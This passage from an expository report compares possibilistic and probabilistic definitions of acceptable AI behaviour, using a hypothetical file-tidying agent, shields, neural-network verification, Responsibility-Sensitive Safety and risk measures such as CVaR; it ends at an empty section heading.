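# Possibilistic and probabilistic definitions of acceptable AI behaviour

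## What it means to call an AI system's behaviour acceptable

A definition of acceptable behaviour for an AI system specifies which outcomes, or how much risk of them, the people responsible for the system will tolerate. Most definitions are either possibilistic or probabilistic. Under a possibilistic definition, behaviour is acceptable only if nothing unsafe can happen, so even a remote chance of an unsafe outcome makes it unacceptable. A probabilistic definition limits how likely unsafe outcomes may be, or how much harm is expected. The same system can be acceptable under one kind of definition and unacceptable under the other, and the two kinds require different knowledge of the world in which the system acts.

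Neither kind of definition is unique to AI. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take the dominant industrial definition of safety from safety science as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Removing all risk is often impossible, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable, and that judgement varies by industry and application. They find no consensus on what a safe AI system is. Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur in February 2025 found none either. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the workshop's report, lists among the things people mean by safety both a condition on what can happen to a small drone, "a quadrotor does not hit the ceiling", and a statistic, "miles driven without accident".

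He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the two kinds as formulas. They have robots and self-driving cars in mind, but the formulas are general. Let x be a scenario, meaning one complete sequence of events, and let f(x) be 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then the requirements are:

- possibilistic: f(x) = 0 for every scenario x that can occur
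- probabilistic: E[f(x)] < θ

E[f(x)] is the average of f over all scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, and this average is the failure rate here. θ is a threshold chosen in advance. The first line contains no probabilities.

### States, actions and what can follow them

Using either formula requires defining what a scenario consists of. An agent that acts step by step is usually modelled with a Markov decision process (MDP). A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to determine what can happen next and how likely it is. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state, and a transition is a step from one state to the next. An MDP consists of a set of states, including a starting state, a set of actions, and a probability for every next state given each state and each action available there. Suilen, Badings and colleagues point out in *Robust Markov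 Decision Processes* (2024) that the model assumes exact knowledge of these probabilities, which is often unrealistic in practice.

An MDP describes how the world responds to the agent's actions. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses those actions, possibly at random and possibly depending on everything that has happened so far. Together they produce trajectories (also called paths or runs), which are alternating sequences of states and actions s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ … The probability of a finite trajectory is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the world then moves to the next state. If any factor is zero, the trajectory is impossible. Otherwise it is possible, and the sizes of the factors affect only how likely it is.

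The support of a state s and action a is the set of next states with a probability above zero, {s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0}, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce an MDP to its supports by removing the impossible transitions and dropping the probabilities from the rest. The result is a graph in which several arrows may leave the same state and action, with no indication of which transition will occur. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism.

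A person can check a possibilistic definition using only the graph of possible transitions in a Markov decision process (MDP) and the actions that the policy may choose. Two MDPs with the same graph and the same permitted actions must therefore get the same verdict. A probabilistic definition also requires the transition probabilities. *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Guha and Raskin, 2020) treats the MDP as a game in which an opponent picks the next state from those with nonzero probability, so the game depends on the same graph but not on the exact probabilities.

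Someone also has to supply the MDP. A world model describes how actions change the world, and people can write one by hand or train one on data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trained world model functionally, as one that condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state and, for a given action, predicts the next internal state along with quantities such as the next observation, the reward and a safety cost. The paper distinguishes this from a simulator, which is any executable mechanism for producing transitions. A simulator built on physics may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one carries assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. A world model's internal state also need not match the real state. Two histories can look the same for predicting reward but differ in something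 an agent must know to choose the safe action.

Last comes the safety specification, the precise statement of which outcomes or risks are acceptable. It marks some states as unsafe and then says what may happen with respect to them. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields, components that check an agent's actions at run time, and contrast the older aim that nothing bad ever happens with a specification of the form

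Pr(the system reaches an unsafe state, starting from s₀) ≤ ν.

The left side is the violation probability and ν is the risk limit.

### An agent that tidies files

Suppose an agent tidies the files on a company's server, which holds the only copy of a customer database. Each of the agent's tasks consists of 100 tool calls, which are requests to software such as the file system. Three states are enough to describe the system's safety: *intact* (the database exists and the task is running), *halted* (the database exists and the agent has stopped) and *lost*. Only *lost* is unsafe, and the system can't leave that state.

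In the state *intact*, the agent has three actions. "Direct delete" removes files at once, but destroys the database with probability 10⁻⁵. "Archive first" copies files elsewhere before deleting them. It has no transition to *lost* in the model, but it is slower, so the agent tidies less. "Halt" ends the task and is always safe.

Suppose the policy is to delete directly on every call. The database survives one call with probability 1 − 10⁻⁵ and survives the task with probability (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰. The violation probability is therefore

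1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009995,

or about 10⁻³: one task in a thousand ends with the database gone.

| The policy always chooses | Possible next states | Probability of loss per task | No loss possible | Risk limit ν = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct delete | intact, lost | about 10⁻³ | fails | passes |
| Archive first | intact | 0 | passes | passes |
| Halt | halted | 0 | passes | passes |

The two definitions respond differently to changes in the chance of loss per call. The possibilistic definition rejects direct deletion whether that chance is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹², because the arrow to *lost* is still in the graph, and accepts it only if the chance is zero. Under the probabilistic definition, direct deletion is acceptable at 10⁻⁵ but not at 10⁻³, where the violation probability per task is about 9.5%, above the 1% limit. The definitions also differ on policies that mix the actions. An agent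 that deletes directly once and archives on the other 99 calls has a violation probability of 10⁻⁵, about a hundredth of the probability when it deletes directly on every call, but the possibilistic definition still rejects it.

A risk limit is also hard to interpret unless it states the period it covers. Over ten tasks, deleting directly carries a total risk of about 0.995%, just under the 1% limit, but over eleven tasks the risk exceeds it. Heck and colleagues' specification has no time limit, and on an endless task a policy of always deleting directly would lose the database with probability one. The deployment thresholds that He and colleagues cite have units for this reason: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects.

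A third way to judge the agent is by expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If the database is worth €100,000, direct deletion has an expected harm of about €100 per task, and the specification could limit that amount instead of the probability.

### Two meanings of "possibilistic"

The word "possibilistic" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. It was used there well before anyone applied it to AI agents, for example in the title of Mantel's *Possibilistic Definitions of Security* (2000). *Noninterfering Schedulers*, by Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, uses the possibilistic semantics of a program to mean ordinary nondeterminism, all the orders in which its parallel threads might run. It obtains the probabilistic semantics by adding a scheduler that gives each branch a probability.

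One of their examples concerns confidentiality. A thread counts a secret number down to zero and then sets a public variable to 2, while another thread sets the same variable to 1. Either thread may finish last whatever the secret is, so both final values are always possible and there is no leak under a possibilistic definition. But if a scheduler picks threads at random, a larger secret makes a final 2 more likely, and an attacker who runs the program many times can infer the secret from the frequencies. The possibilistic definition is more lenient here but stricter in the file example, so calling a definition "possibilistic" describes what it depends on, not how much it forbids.

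"Possibilistic" also has a second meaning, in which possibility is a matter of degree. Lotfi Zadeh introduced possibility theory in a 1978 paper to handle incomplete or imprecise information, as IEEE's *Possibility theory* recounts. In *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, Dubois and Prade, who developed the theory further, give each alternative a degree of possibility, commonly from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two degrees, whereas the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities when the events are exclusive. If the only degrees are 0 and 1, the distribution reduces to a set of alternatives. A support is such a set, and the two meanings coincide only in this case.

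### Chance in the world and ignorance about the model

The figure of 10⁻⁵ represents uncertainty due to chance. Suppose that loss occurs when a deletion collides with a background job that is moving the database. An engineer who knew everything about the system except the exact timing of every process still could not predict which call would cause the loss. The engineer may also be unsure whether 10⁻⁵ is the right figure, which is a different kind of uncertainty.

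*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão et al., 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and illustrates both with a car. If the same force is applied to the car repeatedly, it will not reach the same speed each time, because of small effects that nobody can determine accurately enough. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and a probability distribution describes it well. The car's mass is one definite number, but it may be known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a better scale would reduce it. Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to the possible masses without information on which are likelier, though they grant that when such likelihoods are available, Bayesian methods can treat ignorance as probability too. The two kinds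 of uncertainty often occur together, as in a Markov decision process (MDP) whose transition probabilities are themselves uncertain.

The file agent's model may have a wrong probability or, more fundamentally, a wrong graph. If the true chance of loss is 10⁻⁴ per call, ten times the assumed figure, direct deletion still stays under the 1% limit, at about 0.995% per task. At 2 × 10⁻⁴ it exceeds the limit. The possibilistic verdict is the same for all these figures. The graph would be wrong if, for example, the archive disk sometimes fills up and keeps a truncated copy without reporting an error. "Archive first" could then lead to *lost*, but the model has no arrow for this.

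*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stable from unstable models. Its models give each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. A model is stable if every transition is either ruled out or has a lower bound above zero, so that we know which transitions are possible but not their exact probabilities. It is unstable if some transition's probability could be either zero or positive.

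Ignorance about the model is measured separately from the probability of a violation, though the two are easy to confuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes the probability of safety that the case claims from the confidence that its argument deserves. For example, an engineer might be 95% confident in the claim that the agent loses the database in at most 1% of tasks. The claim that the agent cannot lose the database sets the probability of safety to 1, but the argument for it may deserve less confidence.

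### Worst case over what?

A specification has to define what it quantifies over as well as how to treat chance. There are at least four candidates: the agent's policy, its inputs, its environment and the model that describes that environment.

Engineers often do not know which policy a trained agent follows. Heck and colleagues define, for each state, the lowest and highest violation probabilities that any policy can produce. For the file agent on a single task, the lowest is 0, if it halts at once, and the highest is about 10⁻³, if it always deletes directly. Every policy in this model therefore meets a limit of 1% per task, so the agent could be certified without inspecting it.

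Whether an agent's behaviour counts as acceptable can depend on whether the definition averages the violation probability over inputs or takes the maximum. Suppose one user request in a thousand is worded so that the agent deletes directly on all 100 calls, and that on every other request it archives. The violation probability is about 10⁻⁶ averaged over requests and about 10⁻³ for the worst request. With a risk limit of 10⁻⁴, the agent passes if the definition uses the average and fails if it uses the maximum, though both definitions are probabilistic.

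He and colleagues similarly divide the variables in the environment. Some, such as the weather, follow distributions almost independent of what the AI system does, so it makes sense to assign them probabilities. Others respond to the system, like a person trying to defeat its safety measures. He and colleagues would treat these as adversarial, assuming the worst within the bounds of law and domain knowledge. The corresponding step for models is to require the limit to hold in every MDP in a set of candidates, as in robust MDPs.

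A definition can therefore be worst-case in one respect and probabilistic in another. For example, it might require that, for every request a user could type and every model consistent with the logs, the chance of losing the database is at most 1% per task. A definition can also set different requirements for different outcomes. Berthon and colleagues study policies that must meet some requirements on every trajectory and others only with probability one, or with some probability above zero. The file agent's owner might require that no trajectory lead to *lost*, but require only a good chance that the tidying is finished. The participants in Alur's workshop listed as an open problem how to design a specification language that allows both absolute and statistical definitions.

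## Acceptable means that no unsafe state can be reached

The most common possibilistic definition is a ban on ever entering an unsafe state. Computer scientists were proving that ordinary programs respect such bans long before anyone applied them to AI agents, and they have an exact account of what a ban is and how to prove that a system respects it.

### Safety properties and invariants

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ = s₀ s₁ s₂ … (if the program stops, its last state repeats for ever). A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. P is a safety property if every execution outside P goes irreparably wrong after finitely many steps:

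if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite sequence β.

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and β is any continuation. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls such a beginning a bad prefix.

"The agent never loses the database" is a safety property, because every execution that violates it contains a first moment of loss that nothing later can make up for. "The agent eventually finishes tidying" is not, because an agent that hasn't finished after a million steps may still finish. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A risk limit, such as a 1% chance of loss, constrains how probability is spread over all possible executions. It is therefore not a property of individual executions, and the outcome of a single one can neither violate nor satisfy it.

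The simplest safety properties are invariance properties, which require every state of an execution to lie in a fixed set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a water tank to illustrate the difference between these and other safety properties. The requirement that the water level never fall below one litre is an invariance property. The requirement that a valve, once open, stay open for at least three seconds is also a safety property, but the valve's position at one moment is not enough to check it. It becomes an invariance property if the state also records how long the valve has been open. With such additions to the state, a specification that only lists unsafe states can express any safety property that a finite memory can track.

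Proofs of safety properties use an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no unsafe state and has no transition leading out of it. The system can never leave this set, so the proof covers infinitely many executions without listing them.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

An agent chooses its actions, so the engineer wants to know from which states it can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever happens in its environment. The answer is obvious in the three-state file example, so suppose the agent has a fourth action, "batch delete", which sends a list of files to a background job. This adds a state, *queued*, in which the job is running and the agent can only wait. The job may finish normally or destroy the database.

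| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| intact | direct delete | intact, lost |
| intact | archive first | intact |
| intact | batch delete | queued |
| intact | halt | halted |
| queued | wait | intact, lost |
| halted | none needed | halted |

The computation starts with W₀, the set of all states that are not themselves unsafe, and repeatedly discards states from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set:

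Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some action a in s has all its possible next states in Wₖ}.

Here W₀ is {*intact*, *queued*, *halted*}. The first round discards *queued*, because waiting is the only choice there and may lead to *lost*. The second round discards nothing, because "archive first" keeps the agent in *intact* and *halted* leads only to itself. The computation stops with W = {*intact*, *halted*}.

An action is acceptable if all its possible next states lie in W. In *intact*, only "archive first" and "halt" are acceptable. Direct deletion is unacceptable because it may lose the database at once. Batch deletion cannot lose the database on that step, but it is unacceptable because it leads to a state where the agent has no safe choice left. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this kind of planning to braking a car long before it reaches a cliff.

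W contains exactly the states from which the agent can guarantee that it never reaches an unsafe state. From a discarded state, whatever the agent does, some possible response from the world leads to an unsafe state or to a state discarded in an earlier round. A sequence of such responses no longer than the number of rounds therefore ends in an unsafe state. From a state in W, the agent always has an action that keeps it in W, so W is an inductive invariant for any agent that takes only acceptable actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives the time to compute W as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

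The number of states is usually large, so the running time is less modest than it sounds. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a server give more than a billion combinations.

### Shields that enforce the ban

Alshiekh and colleagues use W to build a shield for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They compute W before the agent starts. The shield can either give the agent a list of acceptable actions at each step, or let the agent choose and replace the choice only when it is unacceptable. The second type would replace the file agent's "batch delete" with, say, "archive first".

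Neither version requires knowledge of the policy, which may be a neural network that nobody understands and that changes during training. But the engineers cannot remove the shield once training ends, because an agent whose unsafe choices always had harmless results may never have learned to avoid them.

In the water-tank example, the tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, so the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, even if that combination of flows hardly ever occurs.

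A classical shield of this kind has two guarantees, which Heck and colleagues restate as a theorem for a risk limit of ν = 0. Assume that at least one policy has a violation probability of zero. Then

- the shield is safe: every policy has a violation probability of zero once the shield is in place
- the shield is maximally permissive: it never changes the choices of a policy whose violation probability was already zero.

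Safety follows from the invariant. To prove permissiveness, suppose the shield blocks an action that the policy might take. That action has a possible next state outside W. From there, whatever the policy does next, some finite series of outcomes, each with positive probability, leads to an unsafe state. The product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so the policy's violation probability was already above zero without the shield. But for every risk limit ν strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct an MDP for which no shield has both guarantees.

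### Surely and almost surely

This proof treats "impossible" and "has probability zero" as equivalent, which is correct for safety properties in a finite MDP but not in general.

If a fair coin is tossed for ever, the probability that the first n tosses all land tails is 2⁻ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the probability of tails for ever is zero. That sequence is still possible, because each toss can land tails. Heads therefore comes up eventually almost surely (with probability one), but not surely (on every possible sequence). Cano Córdoba notes that a run of fixed finite length is possible exactly when its probability is above zero, but that this equivalence fails for infinite runs.

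Suppose that each of the file agent's attempts to archive has a one-half chance of failing harmlessly, and that the agent keeps trying. It will finish with probability 1, but an endless run of failures is still possible. A strict possibilistic definition would reject the agent because it isn't guaranteed to finish, which seems a poor reason to reject it. Losing the database, by contrast, takes finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so a policy that avoids the loss with probability 1 also makes it impossible.

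The equivalence does not hold for continuous quantities, even for safety properties. If a temperature follows a bell curve, the probability that it equals exactly 20 °C is zero, though the temperature can take that value.

### Why a model may allow too much but not too little

An engineer rarely has a model that contains exactly the real possibilities. For a possibilistic definition, it is enough that the model leaves none of them out. Let R be the set of trajectories that can really occur under the shield, and M the set that can occur in the model. If R is contained in M, the model is a sound over-approximation. In that case, if no trajectory in M reaches an unsafe state, then no trajectory in R does either. However, an unsafe trajectory in M may be a false alarm, because it may not be in R.

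Suppose the job that moves the database runs only between two and three in the morning, but the engineer leaves the clock out of the model. In the model, direct deletion can now destroy the database at any hour, so the shield blocks it even at noon, when the job isn't running. The verdict on "archive first" still holds, because leaving out the clock added possibilities and removed none. Simplifying the model therefore sacrifices some usefulness but no safety.

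Coarse models also require less knowledge. The designer of the water-tank shield needs to know that the inflow lies between 1 and 2 litres per second, but not how often it takes each value. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a coarse, finite model can replace an MDP that has infinitely many states or is known only approximately.

A missing transition has the opposite effect and can lead the shield to allow unsafe actions. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the world does something that the model excludes, this counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model. If the model has no transition for a full archive disk, for example, the shield will keep approving "archive first" while the agent destroys data. Models learned from data are especially prone to this error, since a rare transition may never have appeared in the data.

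### What neural-network verifiers can handle

Unlike shields, verification tools try to prove something about the neural network itself, and most of them also rely on over-approximation. In a typical query, the user sets a range for every input and the tool checks whether all the outputs satisfy some condition, for example that every slightly altered version of a photograph gets the same label. Starting from the input ranges, the tool computes bounds for each layer in turn, until it has a region certain to contain every possible output. If the whole region satisfies the condition, the proof is complete. If not, the bounds may be too loose, so the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, or looks for a real counterexample.

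*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports how such tools performed on 25 sets of problems, with networks of very different sizes. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stabilises a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
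| safeNLP | sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | classifies small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | classifies images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | classifies images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The 138 million parameters in the last row overstate the field's progress. Some of the VGGNet16 queries alter only a single pixel, and a large network is much easier to analyse when little of its input can change. The transformer results are probably more relevant to current chatbots, which share the basic design. Their designers cut these transformers down to two or three layers to make them verifiable at all, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The transformer queries let each colour value change by at most 1/255 of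 its range.

Verification has progressed on small networks. The ACAS Xu set has 186 queries about 45 networks. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per query.

The verifiers can also be wrong. In the competition, teams lost 150 points for a false answer and gained 10 for a correct one. One problem set consisted entirely of networks with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reported a proof there probably had a bug. The lowest-ranked tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, and its "safe" answers indicate high confidence rather than proof. The team behind NNV, which came fifth, has a method that works better on large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

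Besides size, another obstacle is that formal verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning, because, as *Science of Safe AI* notes, they seldom have a mathematical form. Nobody knows, for example, how to define "harmful advice" as a range of numbers. *safeNLP* deals with chatbots that should admit to being machines or avoid harmful medical advice, but its proof covers only a small classifier that receives 30 numbers, not the separate language model that turns sentences into those numbers.

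Proving that no unsafe state is reachable takes more than a proof about a network's outputs. The tool must also track, at each step, how those outputs change the world and how the changes affect the network's next inputs. CORA, the tool in fourth place, can do this for a network that controls a car, given equations for the car's motion. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would extend this to far richer world models.

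### The paralysis objection

Even with perfect tools, a possibilistic definition might be useless because it forbids too much. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every useful action has some path to harm.
2. The definition forbids every action that has a path to harm.
3. Therefore the definition forbids every useful action.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise is inaccurate. "Archive first" has a path to harm, since the agent may archive now and delete directly on the next call. The shield still allows it because the agent can refrain from the later deletion. The definition forbids an action only if harm remains possible whatever the agent does afterwards. So the first premise has to be the stronger claim that, after every useful action, the world could still cause harm that the agent cannot prevent.

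In road traffic this stronger premise is plainly true. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. It gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which has no absolutely safe action because another car could hit it whatever it does, even if it stops.

If anything, the objection is too mild. A car that stands still can also be hit, so the definition forbids useless actions as well as useful ones. In a model that included every physical possibility, the backward computation would discard every state, and the shield would allow no actions. The same problem applies to the file agent, because a server can catch fire while the agent is halted. In practice, according to Heck and colleagues, a classical shield may block most actions because it blocks any action that leads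 to harm with even a tiny probability.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The usual reply is that the definition applies to a model, which need not include every physical possibility, and that the model's builders state which events they assume away. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, is a detailed example. It replaces "the car is never in an accident" with "the car never causes an accident", and it requires the car to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. If every car followed the rules, there would be no accidents. The researchers wanted a rule that engineers could verify by reasoning because they estimated that showing a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by driving would take about 30 billion miles.

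The rule for following another car in the same lane shows how the assumptions enter. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. Assume that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. Assume also that the rear car takes a time ρ to respond, accelerates by at most a until then, and afterwards brakes at b_min or harder. The rear car's longest stopping distance minus the front car's shortest one gives the gap that rules out a collision:

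d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max).

If the result is negative, no gap is necessary. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car may need 135 metres to stop and the front car needs at least 56, so the gap must be about 79 metres. The calculation uses no probabilities, and a collision is impossible if the assumptions hold.

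Such rules suit formal proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that cars following RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. The proof leaves the cars' control choices nondeterministic, so it covers every driving style that the rules permit.

The proof does not cover the car's sensors. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead will violate the rule even if its planning is sound. For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go back to a probabilistic target, 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour, and propose to reach it with redundant sensor systems that engineers can test on recorded data. RSS is therefore possibilistic for planning and probabilistic for perception.

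### Choosing the possibilities

The objection is that people still rely on probability when they choose the assumptions, but don't have to write it down. For example, b_max is set at 8 m/s², but some cars can brake harder, and at 10 m/s² the necessary gap would be 90 metres. A car that hits a fallen tree stops almost at once, which would call for the full 135 metres. Presumably people leave out the tree because they judge it too unlikely to justify gaps that long, which would slow traffic severely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that carmakers and regulators will have to agree on the parameters.

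*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online defence of RSS, shows how the assumptions accumulate. It originally stated that cars that follow the rules will have accidents only if their sensors are wrong. A later edit excluded lightning strikes, meteors and pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, and added the words "with some finite and low probability".

RSS excludes some dangers because of who would be at fault, not because they are rare. Negligent drivers are common, but RSS doesn't guarantee that one won't hit the car. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly observes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Part of the hidden judgement is therefore about blame, and better statistics would not settle it.

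The rejoinder seems right, but it doesn't make the stated assumptions worthless. Deciding that meteors are too rare to matter is easier than estimating how rare they are. People can also check a written assumption against what happens. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model to measure how closely simulated driving matches the model, and a similar monitor could detect when a front car brakes harder than b_max.

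The excluded risks also add up, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the file agent's engineer decides that a loss probability of 10⁻⁵ per call is negligible and removes the arrow from direct deletion to *lost*. The possibilistic definition now accepts any number of direct deletions. Over 1,000 tasks the agent makes 100,000 of them, and the probability of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ignoring every event below some probability per step keeps the total risk small only if someone also limits the number of steps and the number of different events ignored.

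## Acceptable means a bounded probability of harm or a bounded expected harm

Small risks that people exclude one at a time can add up to a large one. Every probabilistic definition addresses this by limiting a total, which may be the chance that anything goes wrong, the average amount of harm, or the average harm in the worst cases. The same two agents can rank in opposite orders depending on which total is used.

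### What the limit applies to

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven constraints that researchers place on learning agents. In each case the agent should earn as much reward as it can without breaking the constraint. The joint chance constraint is the risk limit from the start of this report with a time limit added:

Pr(at least one of s₀, s₁, …, s_H is unsafe) ≤ ν,

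where H is the number of steps in a run. "Joint" means that the limit covers the whole run, not each step separately.

A more popular choice is to limit expected cost. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state, here between 0 and 1, and a threshold ξ for the expected total:

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … + γᴴ c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ ξ.

The discount factor γ is normally a little below 1, so later harm counts for less. Discounting is standard for rewards but odd for harm, because with γ = 0.99, losing a database on the hundredth call counts for only 37% as much as losing it on the first. An engineer who considers both losses equally bad can set γ = 1.

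Expected cost is popular largely because expectations add up. A programmer can combine reward and cost into a single score, reward − λ × cost, and adjust the weight λ until the agent meets the constraint. Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise such a score. The probability of ever being unsafe doesn't split into a sum over steps in this way, because a second visit to an unsafe state adds nothing to it. Researchers therefore often replace the joint chance constraint with a stricter one, which rests on Boole's inequality:

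Pr(some step is unsafe) ≤ Pr(step 1 is unsafe) + … + Pr(step H is unsafe).

The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps. If it stays below ν, so does the violation probability.

The replacement can be much too strict. Suppose the file agent deletes directly on all 100 calls, with a violation probability of about 0.1%. The state *lost* is permanent, so a loss on the first call makes every later state unsafe. The expected number of unsafe steps is about 0.05, fifty times the violation probability, so the agent now fails a 1% limit that it passed before. If the model instead assigns a cost of 1 only at the moment of loss, the undiscounted expected cost equals the violation probability.

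Wachi and colleagues point out that algorithms that constrain expected cost also tend to guarantee safety only after training. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a live server. Methods for safety during training usually require a constraint to hold at every step with probability one.

One of the seven constraints mixes the possibilistic and probabilistic approaches. It requires Pr(total cost ≤ ξ) = 1, which allows some harm but no chance of exceeding a budget ξ. For example, the file agent might be allowed to lose three temporary files per task but never four. In a finite model with a fixed number of steps, the constraint is possibilistic, because it depends only on whether some possible run exceeds the budget. If the state records the remaining budget, any state in which the budget has been exceeded can be marked unsafe, and an engineer can compute the acceptable actions backwards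 as before.

Other constraints depend on the shape of the cost distribution as well as its average. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists variance, value at risk and conditional value at risk as the most common. Value at risk at the 1% level is the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 99% of the time. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. A hospital might limit the CVaR of side effects, for example, to reject treatment policies whose average is good but whose worst outcomes are too severe.

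"The worst 1%" needs care when losses come in lumps. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a definition that works for any distribution with a finite expected loss. They call the quantity expected shortfall and show that it is the same thing as CVaR. For a loss L and a worst fraction α,

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) × [E(L × 1{L ≥ q}) + q × (α − Pr(L ≥ q))].

Here q is the largest amount for which Pr(L ≥ q) is at least α, and 1{L ≥ q} is 1 if the loss is at least q and 0 otherwise. The first term adds up the losses of q or more. These may occur in more than a fraction α of cases, so the second term removes the excess.

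### Two policies that split the definitions

Suppose policy X loses £1 million with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses nothing, while policy Y always loses £1,000.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any loss | 0.1% | 100% |
| Expected harm | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Value at risk, 1% level | £0 | £1,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | £100,000 | £1,000 |

The CVaR of X is £100,000 because a tenth of its worst 1% of cases lose £1 million and the rest lose nothing. A 1% limit on the chance of any loss accepts X and rejects Y, while a £10,000 limit on CVaR rejects X and accepts Y. Any limit on expected harm either accepts both or rejects both.

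Acerbi and Tasche warn against measuring the tail by simply averaging all losses at least as large as the value at risk. That method would miss the difference between X and Y. The value at risk for X is zero, so the average includes every case and comes to £1,000, the same as for Y.

Which verdict is right depends on who bears the loss. A firm with £500,000 in the bank can treat Y as a running cost, but a single loss under X would bankrupt it. An insurer with thousands of unrelated policies might not care which it faces. Preferring X makes sense mainly when whether a harm occurs matters more than how large it is, for example if any loss of medical records is a breach of patients' trust.

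An engineer who wants to keep a probability limit can include severity in the definition of "unsafe". For example, a limit of "at most a 0.01% chance of losing more than £10,000" rejects X and accepts Y. A limit on expected harm implies limits of this kind. By Markov's inequality, if losses are never negative, Pr(L ≥ m) ≤ E(L)/m. A £1,000 limit on expected harm therefore keeps the chance of losing £1 million or more to at most 0.1%, which is exactly X's chance of such a loss. But a 1% limit on the chance of a loss doesn't limit expected harm, because the loss can be of any size.

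### Per call, per task, per million tasks

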